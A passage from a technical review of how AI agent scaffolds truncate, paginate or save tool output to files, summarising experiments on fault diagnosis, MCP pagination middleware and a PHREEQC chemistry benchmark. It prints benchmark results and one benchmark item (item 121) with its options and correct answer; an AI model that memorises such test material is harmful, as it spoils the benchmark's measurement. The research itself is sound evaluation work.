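The early list included processes that started while the trace was being recorded. Containers that were already running appeared only in the late list. The agent's scores followed the same division. In both applications the researchers tested, it scored 40 to 55 out of 60 on faults that started a new process, but only 0 to 24 on faults in containers that were already running.

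Sehgal and colleagues first attributed this gap to the limits of kernel traces. After measuring what reached the model, they concluded that their own scaffold was partly responsible, though they could not say how much.

The original explanation could still be partly right. A new process is a visible event in a trace, so a fault that starts one might be easier to diagnose even if the agent receives every record. Comparing the two kinds of fault cannot separate this difference from the effect of the cut.

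Comparing scores before and after the repair doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers also gave the agent two new analysis tools when they fixed the cut. Either change could have improved its answers.

The scaffold had other faults that could have lowered the scores. It divided each investigation among several workers, each with a limited number of steps. In a separate set of 554 workers, 51% stopped exactly at that limit. Another 98 results are missing because workers had to choose to pass on their findings, and these workers passed on nothing. The part of the agent that wrote the final answer treated them as having found nothing.

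### Replaying the cut on recorded results

To check the mechanism without a model, Sehgal and colleagues applied the original head cut and a structure-aware cut to 864 recorded tool results from 31 runs. The head cut broke every result over the limit, while the structure-aware cut broke none.

The head cut affected 50% of the results that listed processes and 43% of the outputs from the agent's own analyses, but only 1% of small summaries. It affected 2.5% of all calls, or about 22, so the percentages for individual tools are based on few cases. The figure in the main evaluation was 34%, so neither is a general rate. How often a limit removes something depends on which tools the agent calls and how large the system is.

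The researchers then replayed the cut on a trace from a production system with 21 containers, one of which had a limit on its processor time. That container, the source of the fault, was one of five running Java programs, each of which produced about 1.4% of the events in the trace. It was already running when the trace began, and its level of activity did not set it apart.

The tool's result was 33,370 characters long, more than five times the limit. The model would have received 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 records in the late list, which was the only list that could identify the culprit.

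A slightly higher limit would not have helped. If 30 early records took up 6,000 characters, all 118 would take up about 23,600, so the limit would have had to be almost four times as high to include even the first late record. Yet the complete result was only about 8,000 tokens, at four characters per token, or 2% of the context window.

### Putting the fault back on purpose

The replay shows what the cut removed, but not how an agent would respond. Sehgal and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They started with the repaired agent and reintroduced its old faults one at a time, keeping the model, tools and task the same. They wrote down their predictions before each batch of runs and logged every later change to the plan.

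The traces came from a coding agent running with limited computing resources, and the researchers knew the cause of each fault. Some faults involved a process that started partway through the trace, and others involved a process that was already running. Traces without a fault served as controls. Every run began with the same one-line description of the symptom. For each kind of fault, the researchers used five recordings and normally ran each configuration three times on each recording. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but this doesn't make the answers fully repeatable.

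They also had to correct their scoring, which at first counted an answer as correct if it mentioned the culprit anywhere, so an agent could get credit for listing several suspects. An audit after 46 runs showed that this had raised one configuration's score from 2 out of 15 to 14 out of 15. From then on, the agent had to name the culprit in its answer field.

None of the 145 runs crashed. The table shows the published results for faults that started a new process. The values for calls, cuts and computations are medians per run.

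| Configuration | Correct answers | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Head cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | 5% more |
| Head cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | 14% more |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | 12% fewer |

The cut did not reduce accuracy here. With the original field order, the agent lost a median of 27 results per run, about 40% of its calls, and still identified the culprit every time. The repaired agent gave one wrong answer, which is probably noise.

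But the agent did more work to get there. It made 28% more tool calls than the repaired agent and ran 32 computations instead of 18. It recorded 11 findings in each of the first three configurations, so its *yield*, the number of findings per computation, fell from 0.61 to 0.34 only because it needed more computations.

The change in token use is less convincing. Reversing the fields without cutting anything reduced token use by 12%, so an increase of 5% or even 14% is weak evidence of an effect. The increase in tool calls is easier to distinguish from noise, because reversing the fields alone lowered the number of calls only from 53 to 48.

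Still, the cut saved no tokens overall. The agent made more calls, each with less text on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### The prediction that failed

The reversed configuration was supposed to show that the cut could cause wrong answers. In the original order, the culprit appeared in the early list, which the cut left intact. Reversing the fields moved that list to the end, where the cut would delete it. In the small example above, a cut at 40 characters would then keep the `running` list and delete both `started` records. Sehgal and colleagues predicted that accuracy would fall.

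The reversal worked as intended. The transcripts show that the culprit was missing from every listing the model received. The agent still named the culprit in all 15 runs, but it made 43% more tool calls than the repaired agent.

The agent did not have to retrieve the missing list to identify the culprit, because it found the same name through its own analyses. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace and accounted for 14.0% of all events. It therefore came near the top whenever the agent made a table sorted by activity, and a head cut preserves the top of a table.

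Fifteen correct answers out of 15 do not rule out a moderate loss of accuracy. If the runs were independent, an agent with a true error rate of 18% would still get all 15 right about 5% of the time. These runs are weaker evidence than 15 independent ones because they repeat only five recordings.

The table also covers only 55 of the 145 runs and omits the more important case, faults in processes that were already running, where the agent was least likely to have another way to diagnose them. Three early attempts to show that the cut reduced accuracy had failed because even the repaired agent could not solve the task reliably. An agent that already gives wrong answers with complete evidence cannot score much lower when some of that evidence is removed.

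### The production trace again

Sehgal and colleagues tried the trace with 21 containers again, this time giving the workers more steps. They ran the agent with and without the cut, using the same prompt in both conditions.

The repaired agent named the correct service in 3 of 6 runs and received no broken results. With the cut, the agent was correct in 0 of 5 runs and received 10 to 14 broken results in each. One would expect this outcome if the late list was the agent's only good source for the faulty service's name.

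However, the sample is very small. If the cut had made no difference and three of the 11 runs would have been correct anyway, all three would have landed in the repaired group by chance about 12% of the time. All the runs also used the same trace, so they cannot show whether the result holds for other faults. The researchers say the replay confirms that the cut destroys data at production scale, but does not prove that it caused the gap in their original scores.

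The three wrong answers from the repaired agent had other causes. Complete evidence made a correct diagnosis possible here but did not guarantee it.

The repaired agent could also request further pages of long results. Every result fitted on the first page, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether an agent would request a second.

### When another route exists

Sehgal and colleagues replaced their failed prediction with the rule that cutting tool output reduces accuracy only when the agent has no other way to find the answer. When it does have another way, the cut makes the agent do extra work.

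Part of this rule is true almost by definition, because an agent can only guess if the scaffold removes the only evidence that identifies the culprit. The rule also claims that an agent with another way to identify the culprit will normally find and use it, and this claim needs testing.

The experiment supports this rule for a very conspicuous culprit, but the researchers formulated the rule to explain those results, so they cannot also test it independently. The reasoning could also become circular, because one can always conclude that an agent had a second route if it succeeded and had none if it failed. A proper test would have to identify the available routes before looking at the answers.

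The researchers plan an experiment that would come closer to this. They want a type of fault that the repaired agent can diagnose reliably even though the culprit does not stand out. They would change only how the scaffold delivers the output, and record for each run whether the culprit was visible, whether the agent could have found it elsewhere, and whether the answer was correct.

Two other studies fit the rule without testing it directly. *LogDx-CI* (2026) compares methods for shortening the logs of failed software builds before a model diagnoses the failure. Agents that could use tools scored 0.749 with a summary written by another model and 0.747 with a filtered log. The filtered log left them more work, since they made 0.97 tool calls per case with it and 0.37 with the summary. However, these were the two best methods, which makes similar scores more likely.

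*LogDx-CI* also changes its recommendation to the filtered log when the model has to diagnose the failure in a single call without tools. The model then has no way to recover anything the filtered log leaves out.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold that replaced old tool results with short stubs after the model had seen them. In some configurations, the agent could use a recall tool to restore the original text. Agents with the recall tool solved more tasks in 15 of 32 matched comparisons, fewer in 14 and the same number in three. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no agent used it.

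The tool may have made so little difference because a coding agent can usually recover information without it, by opening a file again or rerunning a test. The agent may also remember the important part from its first reading. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also limited new tool results to 24,000 characters in every setting, so their comparisons cannot measure any harm from that limit.

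The rule has another weakness when the agent's steps are limited, because extra work can then lead to wrong answers even though a second route exists. In the controlled experiment, the agent had enough steps for 15 to 23 more calls. In the original system, half of the workers in one sample stopped exactly at their step limit, so with extra work some might have run out of steps before they reached the answer.

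### A warning that appears once

None of these experiments involved a safety warning, so what follows is an inference. A warning that a program prints once is more like the inconspicuous container in the production trace than the busy process in the controlled experiment, because its importance doesn't depend on how much activity it causes. If the agent sorted a log by message frequency, most frequent first, the warning would be near the bottom, and keeping only the first lines would remove it again.

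The warning is also harder to recover in a software deployment. Each diagnosis run began with a description of the symptom, so the agent knew something was wrong, and it had to name a culprit. When one source failed, it kept looking. An agent deploying software has not been asked to find a fault, so if the deployment seems to succeed, it has no reason to make the extra calls that let the other agent reach a diagnosis.

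In that case, the agent would carry on, perhaps making fewer calls than if it had seen the warning and stopped to investigate, so extra work would not be the first sign of the loss.

An agent can find some warnings another way, such as the one in the Terraform plan, but it might not be able to do so for a warning from a database migration. If the migration warns that it is about to drop a column containing data, and then drops it, rerunning the command to see the warning will be too late to prevent the loss.

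### Why the loss was hard to notice

The usual measures of an agent's performance would not have revealed this fault. Sehgal and colleagues recorded ten runs of two production coding agents and found that waiting for the model took up a median of 84% of the time. Quick extra tool calls therefore barely change the total time, and a nearly empty context window also looks reassuring.

Better instructions can also hide the fault. When the researchers gave their agent a written diagnostic procedure, it reached the same verdict as when it explored freely, using only 35% of the tokens. A team that saw this improvement might stop investigating, although the scaffold was still deleting records. The procedure worked because the agent needed less evidence. It could also make the agent more likely to miss an unexpected warning, since an agent that goes straight to a few known fields has fewer chances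 to come across anything else, though this is again an inference.

### Seven packages from other developers

Sehgal and colleagues also looked for similar cuts in seven software packages that developers use to build agents. Two cut tool output by position. `langchain-core` kept only the first 500 characters, and `smolagents` removed the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. Three packages did not cut tool output at all, so the context window can fill up instead. Another shortened only its own diagnostic records. The seventh, `langchain`, apparently had the only cut that took the output's structure into account, in a component for running shell commands.

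The seven packages in the survey represent only five projects. `langchain-core` and `langchain` belong to the same project. *AutoGen Developers*, a page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, describes `pyautogen` as a proxy for `autogen-agentchat`, which is also in the survey. The survey also used an outdated version of `crewai`. It used 0.11.2, but CrewAI (2026) had released version 1.15.15 by August.

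The 500-character cut may rarely affect the text an agent's model receives. LangChain's *get_buffer_string* documents a 500-character limit in a function that joins a conversation into one piece of text. The limit applies only if the developer chooses the XML format, which is not the default, and among tool results it covers only those from "server tools", which the model's provider runs. *_truncate()*, a page in Supermodel's independent index of LangChain's code, shows the cut itself and lists a single formatting function that uses it. If this is the code that Sehgal and colleagues found, ordinary tool results would normally reach the model without passing through it.

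Developers can also make a package cut tool output when it doesn't do so by default. OpenAI's *Tool Output Trimmer* describes an optional filter for the Agents SDK, one of the surveyed packages. The filter cuts older tool results of more than 500 characters to their first 200 and adds a marker with the original length. By default, it leaves everything from the second-to-last user message onwards unchanged. It would cut nothing from an agent that works for hours on a single request, because there is only one user message.

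LangChain's shell component discloses more about the cut. Its marker gives both the number of lines at which the output was cut and the total number observed, according to the code in Supermodel's *_run_shell_tool()*. Outside the survey, Pydantic's *tool output limits* lets developers choose between truncation, a spill file and a summary.

That leaves `smolagents` as the clearest match for the original fault. Its limit would also hide the database warning in the 1,400-line Terraform plan. At 50 characters per line, the warning is about 31,000 characters from the beginning and 39,000 from the end, so the 20,000 characters `smolagents` keeps would not include it.

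## A middleware in which no agent asked for the second page

The repaired fault-diagnosis agent could request further pages, but it never received a result long enough to need them. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026), which shares its main title with Vaughan's posts, draws on logs with many longer results. It reports that no agent ever asked for a second page.

### How cursor pagination works

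The logs come from software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that also links Claude Code to outside tools. An MCP *server* offers tools, such as one that lists the open tasks in a project tracker. The *client*, which is part of the agent's scaffold, gets the list of tools from the server and sends it the model's tool calls.

Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) lets a server split a long list into pages and send one per response. Every page except the last comes with a *cursor*, a string that marks a position in the list. The client sends the cursor back to get the next page. The server chooses the page size, and the client must not interpret or alter the cursor.

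A client therefore cannot skip ahead, for example straight to the page of the Terraform plan that contains the database warning.

But MCP defines cursors only for the four operations that list a server's tools, prompts, resources (such as files) and resource templates, not for the results of tool calls. The earlier Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2025) has the same four. Even for these lists, ordinary code can follow the cursors without involving the model. MCP's C# library has functions that fetch every page and return the complete list.

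A developer who wants to split a tool's results has to build pagination into the tool itself, for example as an extra parameter that the model fills in. Petrova and colleagues write that every protocol behind the results in their logs offers pagination. An agent can use that pagination only if the tool exposes it.

### No second page in the logs

The researchers' middleware, devboy-tools, sits between agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and seven outside services, including two project trackers and a chat platform. It shortens long results before they reach the model. In the logs, 37% of calls that listed epics (large work items that group smaller tasks) produced more than 8,000 tokens, as did 28% of calls for a merge request's diffs (the line-by-line changes in a proposed code edit). After an over-long result, the agents went straight on to their next reasoning or editing step.

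Petrova and colleagues do not give the number of over-long results, so it is hard to know how much the lack of second-page requests proves. If there were only 30 such results and agents requested the second page 10% of the time, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no requests. With 300, a rate of about 1% could still go undetected by chance. meteora-pro's *Research*, a page from the middleware's developers, describes 10,644 tool results from 523 sessions, so there may well have been hundreds of over-long ones. That page mentions only Claude Code sessions, whereas Petrova and colleagues report that the pattern held across several coding agents.

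Some of the over-long results may not have had a second page. By default, devboy-tools' *devboy-format-pipeline 0.27.0* splits a result only if it exceeds 100,000 characters, or about 28,600 tokens by the software's estimate. Nine out of ten epic lists in the logs had at most about 43,000 characters. With the default limit, most results above 8,000 tokens would have reached the model whole. However, the paper describes the results as truncated and does not state which limit applied. The logs may come from an earlier version or a lower setting.

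The agents may also have had little encouragement to request more pages. meteora-pro's *Format Pipeline* documents the message that comes with a split result. In its example, the first page contains 15 of 52 changed files, and an index lists the folders, file count and changed-line count for each of the other three pages. The agent can request any page by number, which is easier than following the cursors that an earlier version used. But the index ends with the sentence "You may not need all chunks" (a chunk is a page), so an agent that stops after the first page is following that advice.

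Other developers word the message differently. *mcp pager*, an add-on that splits MCP tool results, comes with an instruction to fetch every page and "Never answer from partial results". *Stratum* (2026) describes a memory system for coding agents that reports the page number, the total and what the current page contains, so that the agent can stop once it has its answer. Giving the same agents each of these messages with the same long results would show how much the wording matters.

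Stopping after the first page may not have been a mistake. The middleware is designed to put the most valuable items first, so the first page may have contained everything the agent needed. The published analysis does not show how often something important was on a later page.

Agents in SWE-agent, by contrast, tended to keep going through search results when they saw them one at a time. This may be because one match rarely answers the question, while several thousand tokens of results can look like enough.

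### Putting the needed file first

If agents read only the first page, the obvious remedy is to choose its contents better. Petrova and colleagues tested this on file searches, where they could check the answer. They used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for quality. For each task, the needed file was one the human programmer's fix had changed. A script searched the project for words from the bug report and kept at most 50 files. The researchers then arranged each list in six ways.

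Keyword ordering compares the words in a file's path with those in the bug report. If the path has *a* words, the report has *b*, they share *k*, and no word repeats, the score is

k / √(a × b).

Suppose the report reads "cart ignores discount code" and the path is `shop/cart/discount_rules.py`. The report has four words, the path has five (counting `py`), and they share two, so the score is 2/√20, or about 0.45. A path that shares no word with the report scores zero.

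| Order of the list | Needed file came first |
|---|---|
| Reversed | 2.6% |
| Random | 22.6% |
| As the search tool returned it | 24.2% |
| Keywords plus four file properties | 30.2% |
| Keywords | 35.0% |
| Keywords, or the original order if nothing matches | 35.8% |

The search tool returns files in the order of the project's folders, an order that did hardly better than chance. Keyword ordering got worse when the researchers added four other properties they had expected to help: the file's depth in the folders, its type, its age and whether its name exactly matched a word in the report.

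The next experiment tested whether a better order leads to better answers. Five models received a bug report and a list of files, and had to name the file most likely to contain the relevant code. The experiment used 100 of the tasks, limited the list to 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and made 4,800 calls in total. Keyword ordering put the needed file first in 70% to 72% of these tasks, compared with 50% for the original order.

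| Model | Correct, original order | Correct, keyword order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| gemma4:26b | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 81.8% | 82.5% |

Accuracy changed by at most 2.8 percentage points, in both directions, and no model's change was statistically significant. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the needed file has to be on the first page, but that its position there does not matter.

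### Does the experiment support that conclusion?

The researchers chose the 100 tasks so that the needed file was always among the candidates. They did not set out to compare lists with and without that file, so the claim about inclusion rests mostly on common sense. A model can hardly choose a file it has not seen, unless it remembers the project from training.

The token limits also removed little. With at most 50 paths, a limit of 8,000 tokens allows at least 160 tokens per path, far more than a file path normally needs. In 56 of the 100 tasks, the list had five files or fewer. So most calls probably showed the model the entire list, leaving nothing for a second page.

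The closest thing to a test of inclusion was accidental. Plain keyword ordering returned an empty list when no path shared a word with the bug report. The last method in the first table falls back on the original order in that case, and it raised accuracy over plain keywords from 84.8% to 87.3% for gemma4:26b and from 79.0% to 82.5% for gpt-oss:20b. GLM-5.1 received only the plain version, so its 2.8-point drop, the largest change in the table, may come from missing files rather than the new order.

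The evidence about position has a different weakness. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the right file was in the list, that they should ignore the order, and that a word shared between the report and the path was the strongest clue. The models thus had instructions to make the same comparison as the keyword ordering, so sorting the list could add little. The researchers included the rule about order to see whether models would follow it. An agent without that rule might favour whatever comes first.

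With 100 tasks, the experiment could also miss a moderate effect. The significance test counts only tasks that a model gets right with one order and wrong with the other. To reach the usual 5% threshold, at least six tasks would have to change, all in the same direction. Claude Opus 4.7 got only about six wrong to begin with. The two smallest models had more room to improve, since they scored between 69% and 76% on the 36 longest lists, but the better order did not help them there. This is useful evidence against a large effect, though from only 36 tasks.

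When the needed file came first, gpt-oss:20b chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 81.1% overall. The length of the lists probably explains this better than the file's position, because a needed file is more likely to come first in a short list, and short lists are also easier. Comparing two orders for the same tasks largely removes the effect of length, and that comparison showed almost no difference.

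The logs recorded no second-page requests, a result that no outside team has confirmed. Two other teams contributed statistics from their own Claude Code sessions, but these covered the order of search results and the value of keywords. Petrova and colleagues say they observed the absence of second-page requests only in their own middleware.

### Another page or a better question

In 221 of the 500 tasks, the needed file was missing from the list of candidates. One missing file was Django's `conf/global_settings.py`, whose path shares no word with the bug report. The researchers attribute these misses to the search, but 136 lists reached the cap of 50 files, which may also have removed some needed files. If the search missed a file, no later page of its results will contain it, so the agent has to run a different search.

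This helps reconcile the logs with *TurnCost*, in which agents often responded to a truncation marker by narrowing their query instead of requesting the next page. Those agents also worked in a command line, where they could write almost any search.

The middleware's agents did something similar when a list gave them few details. meteora-pro reports that agents followed a list with a request for a single issue (a bug report or task) in 43% of turns when the list contained fewer than 200 characters per issue, but in only 2% when it contained 1,500 to 4,000. So these agents did ask for more when they could see which item was incomplete. The same page says they never retried after an over-long result either, while many agents in *TurnCost* did.

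An agent can request the second page without knowing what is missing, so requesting it is a more promising way to find an unexpected warning than running a new search. No agent in these logs did so. An index can help. If it lists a folder called `migrations` on page three, a careful agent has a reason to look there, although the index does not show that a migration deletes a column.

### Relevance and the unexpected warning

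Ranking by relevance favours text that resembles the task, so this middleware may give a low rank to an unexpected warning that has nothing in common with the task. This is an inference, since nobody has measured how the middleware treats warnings.

Suppose an agent has to add a cost tag to a company's web servers, and the Terraform plan lists 150 changed resources, 50 to a page. If the order were random, the production database would have a one-in-three chance of being on the first page. But keyword ordering gives `# aws_db_instance.production must be replaced` a score of zero, because it shares no word with "add a cost tag to web servers". If 50 or more resources have "web" in their names, the database cannot be on the first page.

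The database might be left out even if there were room for it. In one task, plain keyword ordering returned nothing, although there were only two candidates and the limit was 2,000 tokens, because both had scored zero. The fallback applies only when every item scores zero. If the software also drops zero-scoring items when others match, it would return the web servers and leave out the database however high the limit.

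If the task were instead to encrypt the production database, the warning would share the word "production" with the task and move towards the top. Relevance ranking is likely to keep warnings about what the agent is working on and push down warnings about side effects elsewhere, which the agent is least likely to look for.

The middleware's documented rules for diffs and comments use fixed weights instead of keywords, but they could have a similar effect. According to meteora-pro, source code has a weight of 1.00, database migrations 0.60, and lock files, which record the exact version of every outside package, 0.05. The low weight for lock files makes sense for most code reviews, because a lock file can have thousands of lines that nobody needs to read, but a change to a compromised package version would also show up there.

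Each comment counts 5% less than the next newer one, so the oldest of 50 has about 8% (0.95⁴⁹) of the newest comment's weight. If that oldest comment reads "Do not merge until the backup has finished", it ranks last even if it still applies. For job logs, the documentation describes extra weight for lines that contain "ERROR", "FATAL", "Exception" or "panic", but does not list "WARNING". The code in devboy appears to pass job logs on as plain text without this ranking, so the omission may currently have no effect.

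Reading every page might not be enough either. The code in devboy-tools appears to fill the first page with the highest-value items but take the later pages from the list in its original order. With 15 files on the first page, the second would start at the 16th file in the list. A lock file that was third in the list but lost its place on the first page to a source file would not appear on any page.

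## A chemistry simulator whose report was saved to a file

A spill file avoids some of that middleware's faults. It holds every line of the output in its original order, so nothing can be lost between pages. The agent can also search the file or jump to any part of it. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* describes a system in which an agent can write code to filter the saved output or combine it with other evidence.

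There is also a reasonable case for keeping output out of the prompt. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents on benchmark tasks later used, on average, only 27% of the tokens in tool output, and never used 36% of the outputs at all. A line counted as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. That measure misses lines that the agent read and rightly passed over, such as "0 errors". It also can't be applied until after the agent has acted, so a scaffold can't use it to predict which 27% the agent will need.

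There is little evidence that spill files work well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found two accounts from practitioners and no strong studies. It warns that an agent may never open the file, search it for the wrong term, or load a part that omits the decisive line. Zhang and colleagues used the water-chemistry simulator PHREEQC to measure how often agents never opened the file.

### Two files with the same answer

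Each question in the experiment describes a chemical setup, such as acid added to pure water, and asks for one quantity, such as the pH. The agent has 24 steps to write an input file, run the simulator, look at the result and submit one of four options. For numeric questions, the wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so the agent has to compute the value. Without the simulator, no model answered more than 46.2% of the questions correctly.

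Every simulation writes a report. The agent can also ask for a much shorter file with only the quantities it chooses. This file shows them to more digits than the report, which prints them to the same number of digits as the answer options.

The researchers compared two ways of delivering the report. With *inline* delivery, the scaffold pasted the report into the tool result and removed the middle if the report exceeded 100,000 characters. With *file* delivery, the agent received an index of the report's sections and their starting lines, and had to open the parts it wanted. The instructions for file delivery said that the tool result did not include the files' contents and told the agent to read them.

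The questions come from an earlier benchmark, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) found that delivering the simulator's report as a file lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by 7.5 to 9.5 percentage points but did not hurt three stronger models. They thought the weaker models had trouble navigating the report. For the new study, the team reran all 200 questions in the simulator and dropped 42 with defects such as missing units or unstable values. An experienced PHREEQC user tried a sample of 75 of the remaining questions, answered 60 correctly and declined to choose an option for 13.

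### Re-running the simulations

A wrong answer does not show where a run failed. To find out, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the input files from the logs of 5,773 runs and executed them again in 11,007 simulator calls. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, a program then calculated the build, exposure and closure rates introduced earlier, which measure how often the agent computed the correct value, saw it and answered with it, without any person or model judging the runs.

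Several checks support the audit's results. The new report matched the stored one in 4,971 of the 5,009 runs that the team could compare, and the other 38 differed only in the order of their lines. The automatic labels agreed with the researchers' own reading in 52 of 58 runs. Most of the disagreements arose because the right number appeared on a line about something else. The main results also hold for the 93 questions whose correct value occurs only once in the report.

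Across all runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each computed the correct value about as often with file delivery as with inline delivery. Reading only the failures would have suggested that the chemistry was the problem. The team examined 24 runs in which one of these models failed with file delivery on a question it had answered correctly inline, and in 15 of them the agent had never computed the correct value. The models simply made chemistry mistakes on different questions from one run to the next.

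### How an agent got item 121 wrong

Item 121 asks for the pH after the first addition of sulfuric acid to pure water. The options are A (2.750), B (2.751), C (2.748) and D (2.745), and the correct answer is B.

GPT-5.1 wrote an input file and asked the simulator for a separate file containing the pH. After the simulation, the tool result listed the output files and gave a 19-entry index of the report. One entry pointed to line 118, "Description of solution", and the pH, 2.751, was two lines below it.

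The agent never opened the report. It opened its own file instead, which gave the pH as 2.75065. This rounds to 2.751 at three decimal places, but the agent dropped the last two digits and answered A, 2.750.

The report was only 6,957 bytes long, or about 1,700 tokens. If a successful command had produced output of that length, Claude Code would have shown the model all of it. The scaffold here withheld the report only because it saved every report to a file, regardless of size.

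Zhang and colleagues call this *evidence substitution*, meaning that the agent answers from output it defined itself without opening the tool's main report. The table shows how often agents did this with file delivery. The last column compares their accuracy under file and inline delivery, across all runs on the 158 questions.

| Model | Report left unopened | Own file read | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
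|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | 62.9% | −0.5 (−3.8 to +3.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 61.0% | +0.2 (−5.5 to +5.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 86.7% | −7.9 (−14.9 to −0.9) |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | 67.5% | −11.3 (−18.0 to −4.9) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read its own files in most runs, but it usually opened the report too. The loss for GPT-5.2 is not statistically significant in this comparison after correction for testing five models. The fifth model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no detectable loss, but its run logs are too incomplete to determine how often it opened the report.

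The skipping does not seem to be a navigation problem, although the earlier paper had supposed it was. The team manually read 30 losses under file delivery or keyword search, and only one involved opening the wrong section.

### Where the accuracy went

| Model and delivery | Computed the value (build) | Saw it, if computed (exposure) | Answered with it, if seen (closure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, inline | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
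| GPT-5.4, file | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2, inline | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1, inline | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1, file | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

For GPT-5.2, the product of the three rates falls from

0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953 ≈ 60%

with inline delivery to

0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 ≈ 47%

with file delivery. If only the closure rate had changed, the product would have fallen to 52%, so closure accounts for most of the loss.

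Much of the closure loss comes from dropped digits. In some cases, the number an agent saw rounded to the right option but matched a wrong one if the last digits were dropped. With file delivery, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 such cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. The GPT models made this mistake more often when the wrong option appeared digit for digit at the start of the longer number, so they were probably matching digits instead of rounding.

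Counting all these answers as correct shrinks GPT-5.2's loss from 8.4 points to 2.8, and the remainder could easily be chance. GPT-5.1's loss shrinks only from 10.8 points to 8.5, so something else was also going wrong.

Some of the remaining loss came from agents that computed the correct value but never saw it. In 20 of 24 such cases, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 had skipped the report, and it usually answered from a different quantity in its own file. These cases are the closest in the study to a missed warning, because the decisive text was in the report but not in the agent's file.

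GPT-5.4 skipped the report in about four out of ten runs without losing accuracy overall. It lost about ten points in exposure and closure, but it computed the correct value more often with file delivery, which offset part of the loss. The remaining difference was within the range of chance. A team that looked only at final accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that the model was leaving reports unopened.

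GPT-5.4 also skipped the report in a version of the test that asked for the number itself, with no options to match. It left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions and read its own file every time. The grading allowed for small differences in the last digit, so the extra digits did no harm in this version.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview often ran out of steps instead. With file delivery, it made a median of eight file reads per question, compared with two inline, and 80 of its 158 runs reached the 24-step limit without an answer, compared with 33 inline. Its valid answers were right more than 90% of the time with either delivery. The fault-diagnosis agent, by contrast, had enough steps for the extra work that truncation caused.

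### The same simulation, delivered twice

The main comparison leaves some doubt about the cause, because agents in the two conditions wrote different simulations and received slightly different instructions. Agents in the inline condition were told to read further files only if they needed to, while agents in the other condition were required to read files.

Zhang and colleagues removed both differences in a replay with GPT-5.2. They stopped each of its inline runs on 131 numeric questions at the first successful simulation, then continued it twice, once with the report inline and once with the index. Both continuations had the same history, files, instructions and remaining steps, and neither could run the simulator again.

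Over three repeats, the agent answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report inline and in 243 of 393 with the index, a drop of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). The agent could have reached the same report in both cases, so how the report was delivered must have caused the difference.

Accuracy still fell from 75.4% to 65.2% on the 115 questions whose report was short enough to deliver whole, so the length of the reports doesn't explain the drop either. These results cover only one model, and the researchers ran the GPT models without setting a reasoning effort. Newer models, or the same ones with more reasoning, may behave differently.

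### Telling the agent which file to trust

If agents lose accuracy because they answer from the wrong file, telling them which file to use should help, and if they are bad at rounding, reminding them how to round should help. The researchers tested both instructions, placing them in the agent's general instructions and repeating them in every tool result. They also tested a version with no extra instruction, which delivered a report inline if it fitted within 100,000 characters and sent only the index if it was longer.

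| What the agent received | GPT-5.2: report unopened | GPT-5.2: correct once value seen | GPT-5.1: report unopened | GPT-5.1: correct once value seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 57.0% | 83.5% | 48.7% | 89.3% |
| Index and rounding rule | 55.1% | 81.5% | 45.9% | 81.8% |
| Index and name of the authoritative file | 0.0% | 98.8% | 1.6% | 99.2% |
| Whole report if it fitted | 5.3% | 94.9% | 1.1% | 98.5% |

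The rounding rule, which told agents not to drop digits, did not help. Agents that had just read it still dropped digits in 31 of the 44 cases where doing so led to a wrong option. Agents almost never skipped the report when it was named as authoritative, and those that then saw the correct value answered with it about 99% of the time.

With this instruction, GPT-5.2 returned to its inline accuracy. GPT-5.1 improved by about eight points but was still about five points below its inline accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6%, about eight points higher than with either ordinary delivery method. The accuracy gains for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are less certain than the change in what they read, because the version with the index alone was run only once per model alongside these tests.

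Delivering short reports whole worked about as well and doesn't require knowing which file matters. With this method, GPT-5.2 used an average of 59,700 input tokens per question, compared with 61,800 in the ordinary file runs and 65,700 inline. File delivery saved few tokens over inline delivery partly because the agent took more steps, an average of 9.1 compared with 7.2 inline for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* reported larger savings of 11% to 57% for the three strongest models.

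### A recall tool that agents rarely used

Fan and colleagues tested a recall tool that could restore old tool results after the scaffold had removed them. They offered it in 80 of their 176 experimental settings. No agent used it in most of those 80, including all 16 that were outside the main comparison.

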